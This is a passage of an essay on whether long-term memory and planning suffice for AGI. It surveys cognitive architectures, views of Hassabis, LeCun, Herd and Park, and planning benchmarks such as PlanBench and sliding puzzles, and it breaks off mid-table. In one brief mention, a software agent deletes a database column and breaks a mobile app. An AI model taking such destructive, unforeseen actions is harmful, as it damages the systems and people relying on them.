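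The comparison also assumes that the model already has everything else it needs. Restoring Molaison's memory for events would have made him an ordinary healthy adult, because he still had his senses and the habits of thought he had formed before his operation. Adding the same kind of memory to a language model would make it the equal of a healthy adult only if it already had the other abilities, which again depends on the premise about general reasoning. A defender could answer that training has given the model so many skills that it needs to learn few new ones on the job, and that developers release a better model every few months. This is a good answer for common kinds of work, but it is less convincing for a job with peculiarities that nobody outside the company has written about.

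The comparison to amnesia can also support a different remedy. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes the lack of any path from the context window to the weights as "a computational form of anterograde amnesia" and expresses hope for models that update their weights. This use of the comparison fits the medical condition at least as well, since people with amnesia also struggle to turn recent events into lasting knowledge.

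### The older search for a sufficient set of mechanisms

Researchers were listing the ingredients of intelligence long before language models. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a physical symbol system, a machine that stores and manipulates symbols, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Their claim is as strong as the claim that memory and planning are enough. In the early 1980s Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began work on Soar, an attempt to specify a fixed set of mechanisms that could serve for any task.

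Soar keeps the current situation in working memory and its knowledge in if-then rules. In each cycle, the rules propose and compare actions, and Soar selects one. If the rules can't settle the choice, Soar creates a subgoal to settle it. Through a process called chunking, it then saves the result as a new rule so that it can act at once the next time.

The older architectures had general mechanisms but lacked general knowledge, because people had to write most of the starting rules by hand and much of what an ordinary adult knows is hard to put into rules. Language models supply that knowledge, which is why the old designs look promising again. Herd's 2023 essay starts from ACT-R, another architecture of the same family, and replaces the rule matching that chose the next mental step with a language model. *Architectural Precedents for General Agents using Large Language Models* (2025) describes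 finding mechanisms "sufficient for general intelligence" as one goal of AI. It looks for design patterns that recur in the older architectures, identifies which of them have reappeared in language-model agents, and uses the others to predict what the agents still lack.

Decades of work on these architectures didn't produce AGI. Defenders of the claim can fairly say that the older systems had memory and planning without a capable base model, so their failure isn't a counterexample. But chunking changed how Soar itself behaved, so that solving a problem it had once worked through became automatic. A coding agent with fixed weights can save its solution in a file, but it has to find the file, read it and reason from it every time.

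### Has it already happened?

Some people think AGI has already arrived. On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced on X that it had arrived with GPT-6 Astra and congratulated OpenAI (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such declaration that year. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

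Huang has an obvious commercial interest, as TechSpot noted in its headline. In his post, he says OpenAI trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, but he doesn't define AGI or mention memory or planning. If anything, he credits the base model.

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, considers the argument that AGI appeared in early 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code. On this argument, the decisive advance was the harness, the software around the model. Its note files were a crude memory that imitated continuous learning while the model's weights stayed fixed.

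Thompson supports the idea with a comparison to human history. Speech, like a context window, is effective but easily lost, and writing let people accumulate knowledge on a large scale without needing better brains. This is a serious argument for external memory, but it leaves out how studying changes the reader. Someone who studies an engineering textbook for a year can use what they learned without opening the book, while a model with fixed weights has to look the material up every time.

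Thompson rejects the argument because he thinks an AGI must learn continuously. He gives the example of planning a home server with Claude's help in August 2026. Claude's training data ended in January, when computer memory was expensive but cost far less than it later did. Claude kept getting the costs wildly wrong and advising him to wait for prices to fall. The advice to wait supports his view better than the wrong prices do. A web search or a one-line note could correct a price, but the advice probably came from a general picture of the market that Claude had absorbed in training, which a one-line note is less likely to change. Thompson adds that it may not matter whether note-taking counts as AGI, given how much people have achieved by writing things down.

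### How Herd's view has changed

As of September 2026, Herd's profile still makes the comparison from 2023 and presents episodic memory and executive function as the additions that could produce a "real" AGI. But Herd's idea of executive function has changed. In 2023, Herd thought engineers could largely write it as a set of prompts. Herd has since called that analysis incomplete, and now thinks executive function consists mostly of skills for managing one's own thinking, which people learn slowly and then stop noticing.

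In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, Herd (2026) suggests that a shortage of metacognitive skills is a major part of what separates AI agents from competent people. One such skill is recalling your provisional conclusions before you change the subject, which is mostly hard because you have to remember to do it at the right moment.

Herd's main evidence is a November 2025 study by Kargupta and colleagues, who compared people thinking aloud with the written reasoning of 18 models on the same problems. The people spent much more time thinking about how to approach the problem. The models were capable of the same behaviour but often failed to use it unprompted, as Herd would expect if control is what they lack. But when the researchers prompted models to use the kind of thinking that helped most on each task, performance fell almost as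 often as it rose. It fell more often for weaker models, and the researchers didn't try the prompts on DeepSeek R1, the strongest model in the study. Stronger models may well respond better, but the result counts against supplying executive function through instructions.

Herd's view of memory has also changed. In a series of essays co-written in June 2026, Herd counts an agent's note files as an early form of continual learning and allows that major advances in it may not need a breakthrough. Herd also sees a strong case that some of the learning will require changes to the weights, because models handle many interrelated ideas poorly in their context windows. So Herd still thinks memory and executive function could be enough, but the memory now probably includes learning in the weights, and the executive function includes skills that an agent may have to acquire through practice.

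## The case that something else is missing

People who doubt that memory and planning are enough tend to make two different complaints, often in the same interview. The "not yet" complaint is that nobody has built these abilities, because agents forget, recall the wrong things, or can't plan far ahead. The "not enough" complaint is that an agent with a perfect memory and flawless plans would still fall short of a person.

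Only "not enough" contradicts the claim, since an agent that lacks $M$ or $P$ is no test of it.

One way to tell whether a critic thinks something else is missing is to ask whether today's systems would be AGI if they had better memory and planning. Ben Thompson, who doesn't call Claude Code AGI because it doesn't learn continuously, might well say yes if the new memory changed the model. Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed's call for systems that learn from their own experience is also largely about memory, if memory includes changes to the weights. Someone who thinks agents have poor judgement might still say no, because it isn't obvious that a better memory would improve their judgement.

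### What Hassabis wants

Demis Hassabis makes both complaints. Kantrowitz (2026) interviewed him at Davos in January, when he was still DeepMind's chief executive, for *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. Hassabis guessed that AGI needed one or two more big breakthroughs, such as continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, and better long-term reasoning and planning. By "efficient" he meant storing only the important things, as he says the brain does.

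He wanted a model that changes as it works with someone, beyond just having that person's data in its context window, and he said nobody had worked out how to do this. The best earlier work he could point to was DeepMind's own, on programs such as AlphaZero, which taught itself board games from scratch. He wasn't sure those methods would carry over from games to the messy real world.

Hassabis defines AGI as having every cognitive capability that people have, including Einstein's and Picasso's, and he adds physical skill. Without these further requirements, he would count as a supporter of the claim, at least on the reading that puts deep memory inside the model. The next month, in New Delhi, he also asked for consistency, according to Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO*. He said models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still get elementary maths wrong when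 a question was put a certain way.

| What Hassabis asks for | Does it fit the claim? |
|---|---|
| Better memory, more selective context | Yes |
| Long-term planning | Yes |
| Continual learning | Yes, if memory includes changes to the weights |
| World models | Yes, if planning includes working out how the surroundings behave |
| Consistency | No, unless a "capable base model" is consistent by definition |
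| Invention | No, unless memory and planning produce it |
| Physical skill | No, though many definitions of human-level leave it out |

World models are on the list because Hassabis thinks long-term planning depends on them. He regards Veo, Google's video generator, as a step toward one, since a model that can produce 10 or 20 seconds of a realistic scene has learned something about how liquids and objects behave. A robot with a good world model could simulate many ways of doing a job before trying one.

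His other example is weaker. Someone who spends four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years' time is planning, but they mostly need to know about universities and employers, which plenty of text covers. Even so, Hassabis seems to want the physical kind of world model. At Cannes in June, he doubted that models could reach AGI by improving themselves on text and code alone, as AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026) reports.

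Inconsistency is harder to explain as a lack of memory or planning. A model that fails an easy sum because of the wording hasn't forgotten anything, and there is hardly anything to plan. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* gives an example from GPT-5.2, which is now well out of date. A user who had lost a pair of AirPods at home asked whether AirPods could play a sound while shut in their case. The model correctly said no, then advised opening the case, which the user couldn't do without finding it first.

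A defender of the claim that long-term memory and planning are enough could call this a planning failure, since imagining the first step of the advice would have exposed the problem. That may be right, but if "planning" covers every avoidable mistake, the claim becomes trivially true. It is simpler to say that a capable base model wouldn't make such mistakes, and to see whether better models stop making them.

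Huxiu's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026) reports that Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chair, named two main gaps at MIT on 3 December, consistency and originality. Memory and planning weren't among them, but this is only weak evidence because Huxiu printed an edited selection of the conversation in Chinese. If the list does reflect his current view, he has moved in under a year from a mixture of both complaints to thinking that memory and planning are not enough.

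Oddly, Hassabis also became more optimistic. In January he put AGI five to ten years away, but *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports a later forecast of two to three years. He evidently expects somebody to close the remaining gaps quickly.

### Park's argument from the hippocampus

Psychologists group episodic and semantic memory together as explicit memory, and contrast it with implicit memory, which includes skills and habits. An explicit memory can form after a single experience, with the help of the hippocampus. Implicit memory builds up through repetition, mostly in other regions such as the basal ganglia. Park (2026), in *Position*, uses this distinction to argue that language models lack a kind of memory that planning requires. The argument goes roughly like this:

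1. A language model learns as implicit memory does. Training corrects its errors a little at a time over an enormous number of examples, and the trained model then responds automatically to its prompt.
2. In people, long-term planning depends on explicit memory, because imagining a future event means recombining pieces of past ones.
3. A language model therefore needs an explicit memory of its own before it can plan over long periods as people do.

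Good evidence links memory to imagination, some of it from Hassabis, who was a neuroscientist before he founded DeepMind. The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years* recounts that patients who had lost their memory from damage to the hippocampus had also lost the ability to imagine the future. Park cites a 2007 paper by Hassabis and Eleanor Maguire on how episodic memory constructs scenes.

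Park accepts that reasoning models already plan well inside the context window, their equivalent of human working memory. They have trouble with work that doesn't fit in the window, such as a 1,000-page book or a year-long project made up of daily tasks.

The memory that Park wants is neither a notebook nor a retrained model. It gives each experience a sparse index $S$, a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero. A table $A$ holds the strength of the link between every pair of entries in the index, and storing an experience immediately strengthens the links among its active entries. This takes one exposure and, unlike ordinary training, doesn't depend on correcting an error. Later, a fragment of the experience is enough to bring back the rest:

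$$S_{\text{retrieved}} = \sigma(A\,S_{\text{partial}}).$$

Here $\sigma$ keeps only the strongest entries, and a second table turns the recovered index back into a full memory.

This looks promising for Newman's cable technician. Suppose the last visit activated entries for the technician, the van and the lack of parking. Booking another visit would activate the technician's entry, and the links would bring back the lack of parking without a search, even if that memory didn't resemble the question. But the links would also bring back the technician's name, Chip, because it belonged to the same visit. The agent would still need some way to tell which association is useful. Park lists eight requirements for such a memory but doesn't present a working system, so there are no results to show whether this would work.

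Even if Park is right, it follows only that $H \Rightarrow M$ and that long-term planning also needs $M$. This helps Herd somewhat, since it would explain why better memory improves planning. But it doesn't follow that a system with both $M$ and long-term planning would match a person, and Park doesn't say it would. The proposed memory indexes whatever the language model produces, so it works well only if the model's own reasoning is explicit, which Park leaves open. The conference abstract of *Position* is even milder, calling explicit memory "a cornerstone" where the full paper has "the cornerstone".

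The necessity claim is also questionable, because Park infers what machines need from how brains happen to work. Henry Molaison still scored above average on an intelligence test after a surgeon removed much of his hippocampus on both sides. He could draw on knowledge from before the operation, but a language model can similarly draw on its training.

Park also writes that solving hard logical problems by statistical habit alone would be "nearly impossible". Models with no hippocampus have since proved famous theorems. Park explains surprising successes by saying that a machine's implicit learning gets far more data than any person's and a more powerful method of correcting errors. This may well be true, but it weakens the argument. If nobody knows how far implicit learning can go, it's hard to be sure that it can't handle a year-long project.

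Park proposes teaching a model addition and the definition of multiplication, keeping all multiplication problems out of its training data, and testing whether it can multiply large numbers. Success would be strong evidence of explicit memory. Park would also accept, as indirect evidence, a model that keeps track of a rapidly changing situation for a long time without writing it down, since with written notes it might manage using only a chain of habits. Ruling out notes seems too strict a test for human-level AI, because a bookkeeper who works everything out on paper is still doing the job.

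### LeCun's argument from the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, so adding memory and planning to one would be improving the wrong thing. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, and ran Meta's AI research for 12 years before leaving to found AMI Labs. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he argued in Paris in July that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

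Text is unusually convenient to learn from. A model that predicts the next word chooses from a fixed list of tokens. A camera produces millions of numbers every second, and nobody could predict most of them, because they depend on details such as exactly how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun thinks next-word prediction does well at coding and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, and that most information in the real world isn't predictable in that way (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

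AMI Labs is working on a design called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which avoids predicting the leaves. An encoder $e$ turns an observation $x$ into an abstract description, and a predictor $p$ estimates the description that will hold after an action $a$:

$$\hat{s}' = p\big(e(x), a\big).$$

Training brings the prediction $\hat{s}'$ close to $e(x')$, the description of what actually happened next. The description can omit details such as leaves and keep the fact that the car ahead is braking. To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in the predictor and picks one whose predicted result is close to the goal. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that LeCun contrasts this approach with a model that predicts the next word or imitates patterns in what people have produced.

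His evidence is mostly about robots and cars. In Seoul in October, he complained that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do "even without any training". No one has a level-five self-driving car, one that can drive anywhere a person can with no human backup, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. Yet AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams.

These comparisons slightly overstate how quickly young people learn, because the 10-year-old has handled objects for ten years and the teenager has watched traffic from the back seat since infancy. LeCun would presumably agree, since his point is that such experience teaches people how the world works. The examples support the value of that experience, but they don't show that a person could learn to drive in an afternoon without it.

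### How good are robots now?

The evidence on today's robots mostly favours LeCun. *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026) covers a talk in October by Quentin Garrido, a researcher at AMI Labs. Garrido proposed combining a world model, which predicts what will happen, with a model that quickly turns what the robot sees into movements. He also cited a study in which robots succeeded at 70% of their tasks.

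That figure means little unless we know how hard the tasks were, but a 70% success rate is low for anything with several parts. If a chore consisted of five such tasks and the failures were independent, a robot would finish it in $0.7^5$, or about 17%, of its attempts, which most families wouldn't accept from a 10-year-old.

Researchers outside AMI Labs have similar doubts about current methods. Edaily's *데이터만 쌓아선 범용로봇 못 만든다"···MIT 석학이 제시한 해법은* (2026) reports that Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, said in Seoul in July that data alone is unlikely to produce a robot as clever as a person. Kaelbling wants robots that understand the world, interpret goals and reason about the results of their actions. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes how Louis Castricato began to feel he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year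 of studying language models. Opinions like Castricato's show which approaches some researchers favor, but they are weaker evidence than whether robots can do tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

Self-driving cars are a better example for the other side. Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several cities, though only within set areas, which makes them level four. Level five is a very demanding standard, and a car that never reached it could still drive better than most people on most roads.

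Physical skill may not be necessary for human-level thought, since someone with no use of their arms or legs can be a first-rate physicist. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities include no bodily skill, and the Google DeepMind standard that Todd describes covers only non-physical tasks, although DeepMind's co-founder wants physical skill included. People born blind think as well as anyone else without taking in any visual data, which weakens LeCun's argument from the amount of such data. They do have touch and hearing, so LeCun could still say that some experience of the physical world is essential.

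Most of LeCun's argument also holds without robots. He says that a system acting "in the real world or the digital world" has to predict the consequences of its own actions. The agent that deleted the `full_name` column worked only in software, and it broke the mobile app because it didn't foresee the effects of the deletion. In this form, LeCun's argument calls for better planning, so his answer on $P$ is "not yet".

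LeCun still disagrees with Herd about $C$, since Herd thinks a language model can serve as the base and LeCun doesn't. Hassabis agrees with Herd. He told Kantrowitz he was sure that large foundation models (a class that includes language models) would be a key component of AGI, and unsure only whether they would be the whole of it. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence for their view, because the benchmark's games make a player work out what its actions do. LeCun could fairly reply, as the ARC Prize Foundation does, that the world is much less predictable than the games.

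### Can models invent?

In January Hassabis was unimpressed by AI's progress on the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He said that solving any number of them would still be far from true invention. In May The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved one of the best known, Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the pattern of the prime numbers that had probably been the most famous open problem in mathematics.

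Even LeCun, who said in October that current AI mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated, made an exception for mathematics and software, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

Hassabis did not change his view. At MIT, the month after the proof, he said that coming up with something like the Riemann hypothesis is often much harder than proving it. The history of the hypothesis makes it a strange example. Bernhard Riemann stated it almost in passing in an 1859 paper, remarked that he had briefly tried to prove it, and moved on. Proving it took more than 160 years. Hassabis probably means that very few people could have thought to ask the question, which is true, but that doesn't make asking it harder than proving the answer.

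The line between answering questions and inventing ideas is also less clear than he suggests. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes another AI-generated proof from November, which established that multiplying two very large $n$-by-$n$ tables of numbers takes about $n^{2.25}$ steps and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so OpenAI's models had to find the right statement as well as prove it, although the question was decades old.

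In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Terence Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but called solving them only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. Their main complaint was that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, so the paper shouldn't be read as testimony that models can't invent. But their point about proxies does apply to the claim that long-term memory and planning are enough. Solved problems are weak evidence of whether a system could decide which problems deserve a decade of work, which mathematicians also have to do.

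Whether invention contradicts the claim depends on whether it is a separate faculty or something that memory and planning produce between them. Hassabis's own research favours the second answer. He reasoned that if remembering means rebuilding an event from its parts, then imagining should use the same machinery to build something new from those parts, and the patients with hippocampal damage bore him out. On that view an inventor assembles candidates $x$ from a store of remembered pieces $X$, and looks for the best one by some measure of value $V$:

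$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} V(x).$$

DeepMind has built systems of this kind. AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search, and AlphaEvolve combines language models with evolutionary methods, which keep the better candidates and vary them.

The difficulty is $V$. It is easy for a proof, because software can check whether each step follows. Hassabis expects AI to succeed first in mathematics and other fields with checkable answers, and to take longer in sciences that need experiments. There is no such check for a conjecture, because its value depends on what other people later manage to do with it.

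His question about whether a system could have invented Go illustrates the problem. A program could assemble thousands of board games from the rules of existing ones, play each game against itself, and measure how much room there is for skill. It would probably find some deep games, but it would have a much harder time predicting which of them people would still want to play after two thousand years.

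Memory can supply the pieces of an invention and planning can search through ways to combine them, but inventing also takes the taste to judge which combinations are good. If the base model learned that taste from everything people have written about good ideas, the need for invention doesn't count against the claim that long-term memory and planning are enough. Without that taste, a better memory would give the model more pieces but wouldn't help it combine them well.

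According to Business Chief, Hassabis has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. The test is a good idea, but a failure would be hard to interpret. There is far less text from before 1911 than today's models train on, so the base model would be weaker. Einstein also had four years, his notebooks, and a friend who taught him the geometry. A failure in a single session would show only that the model lacked his memory and his time. A failure would count against the claim that long-term memory and planning are enough only if the test used an agent that could work on the problem for years and remember what it had tried.

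Almost every human would fail this test too. When Kantrowitz suggested that a system that could do all this would be superintelligent, Hassabis disagreed, because individual people have done it and AGI should match what the human brain can do at its best. Hendrycks and colleagues require AGI to match a well-educated adult, and most well-educated adults have never come up with a theory of physics.

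## Can models plan when the rules are given?

Hassabis and LeCun both think today's systems lack long-term planning, but their examples mix planning with other difficulties. A robot that drops a plate, for example, may still have had a good plan. Planning researchers test planning more directly by giving the model every rule, the full starting position and the goal, so that it only has to work out what to do.

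### What a planning problem contains

Suppose a truck is in Lille, a package is in Paris, and the package has to get to London. Roads connect Lille to Paris and London. A formal description of the problem lists the facts true at the start (the initial state), the facts that must be true at the end (the goal), and the available actions.

Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that change the facts. Driving from Lille to Paris requires a truck in Lille and a road between the two cities. It deletes the fact "truck in Lille" and adds "truck in Paris". In general, if $s$ is the set of facts that are true now, the action $a$ is legal only if $s$ contains all of its conditions, $\text{pre}(a) \subseteq s$. The new state is then

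$$s' = \big(s \setminus \text{del}(a)\big) \cup \text{add}(a).$$

A plan is a list of legal actions that leads from the initial state to one that contains the goal.

| Step | Action | Truck | Package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Lille | Paris |
| 1 | Drive to Paris | Paris | Paris |
| 2 | Load the package | Paris | In the truck |
| 3 | Drive to Lille | Lille | In the truck |
| 4 | Drive to London | London | In the truck |
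| 5 | Unload the package | London | London |

The shortest plan begins by driving away from London. Software can check it line by line, and would reject a plan that began with loading, because the package isn't in Lille. Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), with the general rules in one file and the particular task in another. They usually check plans with a program called VAL.

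Finding a plan is much harder than checking one. With 10 trucks, 20 packages and 30 cities, each truck can be in any city and each package can be in any city or truck, so there are $30^{10} \times 40^{20}$ possible states, or more than $10^{46}$. Classical planners are programs that search this space using heuristics, which are quick estimates of how far a state is from the goal. Satisficing planning requires only a valid plan, while optimal planning requires a shortest one.

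### The finding that language models couldn't plan

In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models. Its best-known puzzles come from Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another. The puzzles had at most five blocks and needed at most 16 steps, yet the models of the time couldn't solve them reliably. When the researchers replaced words such as "stack" with unrelated ones, the models failed almost completely. Valmeekam's group concluded that the models were recalling something similar to plans they had seen, without working out what each action would do. In 2024 Kambhampati argued that a language model can't plan by itself but can suggest plans for other software to check.

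Some of these failures were simple to fix. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, check the conditions of each action in its plan and try again if it found a mistake. Its success rate on PlanBench's Blocksworld puzzles rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. The model's weights hadn't changed, so it could already apply the rules but often didn't, which fits Herd's view that models mainly lack control over their own thinking.

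The old finding is still influential. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026) cites work by Valmeekam's group as evidence that even o1-style models can't plan reliably, although the best models were much stronger than o1 by then.

### 360 new tasks

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test than PlanBench. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, to reduce the risk that models had seen the answers in training. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps.

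Each model received the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, which won the competition's satisficing track, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about the same as LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use for comparison. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20, so most of the progress came with models trained to reason at length before answering.

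| Domain | What the task involves | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearranging stacks of blocks | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack | Making and serving sandwiches, with allergies | 44 | 40 | 23 |
| Floortile | Painting a pattern with robots | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic | Running an elevator | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers | Coordinating planetary rovers | 16 | 15 | 31 |
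| Sokoban | Pushing boxes onto marked squares | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner | Collecting spanners and tightening nuts | 45 | 44 | 30 |
| Transport | Delivering packages by road | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| **Total** | | **245** | **231** | **234** |

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks depends on the mix of domains. It did very well at making sandwiches and tightening nuts, where the same few actions repeat, but it solved only about half as many Rovers tasks as Scorpion Maidu and also trailed in Miconic, Sokoban and Transport. Counting only the best result in each domain, the three classical planners solved 253 tasks and the seven language models solved 247. It is fair to say that the language models rival the classical planners, but not that they overtake them.

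To find out how much the models relied on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner. The number of tasks solved fell from 205 to 152 for GPT-5 and from 157 to 93 for DeepSeek R1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, found a large effect in a similar test. With meaningless names, Qwen 2.5-72B's valid plans fell from 27 out of 40 to 16, about the same proportional loss as DeepSeek R1's. But Qwen 2.5-72B is a much older model, and they capped its output at 2,048 tokens, while Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used all of its 65,536 reasoning tokens on a scrambled task. The study is good evidence that names affect how well weaker models plan, but it provides little evidence about the best models.

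Scrambling the names doesn't entirely rule out recall. Gemini's written reasoning often identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of the rules alone, though never the other four domains, and its training data may have included similar puzzles. But scrambling lowered its score by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it identified and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its performance depended mainly on recall, its score should have fallen much less in the domains it identified.

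The models also need far more computing resources than classical planners. A classical planner runs on one processor core and often finishes within seconds, whereas DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. A language model also can't guarantee that its plan is valid, that it will find a plan whenever one exists, or that the plan is as short as possible. VAL can detect invalid plans, but it can't produce a plan when the model fails to find one.

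Corrêa and colleagues compared models with software, not with people, which is the more important gap for the claim that memory and planning are enough. Very few people could write out a 1,000-step plan in one attempt without a mistake, so a model that fails on a problem with 400 blocks may still plan better than the average adult. Human-level work may also seldom require solving such problems.

### Valid plans and short plans

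When Gemini 3.1 Pro solves a Blocksworld task, it often puts every block on the table and then builds the goal arrangement. The plan works, but it can waste a lot of moves.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find shortest plans. They used Blocksworld tasks in which the blocks for the goal tower start in separate stacks, so the shortest plan has a known length. If $T$ is the set of blocks needed and $\text{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of block $b$, that length is

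$$C = \sum_{b \in T} 2\,\text{depth}(b) + 2\,(|T| - 1).$$

Gemini found a 22-action plan for the simplest large-scale task, in which one needed block is under seven others and a second is under three. Moving a block takes two actions, one to pick it up and one to put it down. Clearing the two needed blocks therefore takes $14 + 6$ actions, and stacking one on the other takes 2 more.

Gemini produced valid plans for 43 of the 124 tasks in the three main sets used by Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, and 38 of those plans were as short as possible. Their claim of "near-perfect precision" is fair for the plans that worked, but about two thirds of the plans failed. The classical planners did worse, though they had only 60 seconds per task, compared with 30 minutes in the test by Corrêa and colleagues.

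Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of a successful plan, however long the plan was. This suggests it was working through the plan move by move. Its written reasoning also suggests this, since it listed the blocks above each target before it began to move them. At about 47 tokens per step, a 1,000-step plan would need about 47,000 tokens.

The structure of these tasks helped, because clearing one stack never interfered with clearing another. When each stack held two of the needed blocks, Gemini produced valid plans for 18 of 50 tasks, and only 5 of those plans were the shortest possible. So it had found a very good method for the simple version but had trouble adapting it to this one.

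Newer models are much more reliable, but they still waste moves. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, October 2026) tested models on four-by-four puzzles, where you slide numbered tiles into order using one empty square. Each model had to give a shortest solution in a single response, without tools. The main test had 320 boards that needed between 10 and 40 moves, and each model tried every board three times.

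| Model | Solved | Solved in the fewest moves | Average extra moves when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 |

(Haiku wastes fewer moves than Sol partly because the boards it manages to solve are easier.)

The number of wasted moves grows quickly as puzzles need longer solutions. Astra still solved every board that needed 50 or 60 moves, but it took an average of 71 more moves than necessary, more than doubling the length of the solution. A planner doesn't have to find the shortest solution to count as human-level, since most people who solve a sliding puzzle take a roundabout route. Any legal move in the puzzle can also be undone. Extra steps would matter more in a task where each one cost money or some were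 irreversible.

Success on one kind of puzzle doesn't reliably carry over to another. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 solved 26% of 50 difficult mazes in October tests. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had solved none of 200 in April. That is fast progress, but a model that solves every sliding puzzle and fails about three quarters of the mazes doesn't yet have a general ability to plan under known rules.

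### Sokoban and the 25-move limit

In Sokoban, an early mistake can make a puzzle unsolvable. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. In the test by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 each solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks.

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces Sokoban to a straight corridor with one player, one box and one goal, so the player only has to push the box to the far end. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B all did worse when the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and they failed almost completely in the longest corridors, of up to 100 squares. The paper suggests that this is a fundamental limit on planning ahead.

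Their own explanation points to something more ordinary. They think the models lose count of the squares. If a model has a chance $p$ of slipping at each square, its chance of getting a corridor of length $\ell$ right is

$$(1-p)^{\ell}.$$

With an error rate of $p = 2\%$ per square, a model would get a 25-square corridor right about 60% of the time and a 100-square corridor about 13% of the time. A corridor has only one route, so the model only has to work out the number of pushes. Twenty-five moves is not a general limit, because models in the larger test wrote plans of several hundred steps that VAL accepted. The corridor errors are still worrying, because a planner that miscounts a row of identical symbols will make mistakes in real tasks too.

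### The argument that reasoning isn't planning

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a deeper objection in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. They argue that a model reasoning step by step picks whatever looks best next, and that this isn't planning, however well the model does it. They describe the model as giving each action $a$ in situation $s$ a local score $\hat{u}(s,a)$ and taking the action with the highest score, which computer scientists call a greedy policy.

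Suppose an agent has two possible first actions. After either one, only a single second action is available.

| First action | Local score | Reward after step 1 | Reward after step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
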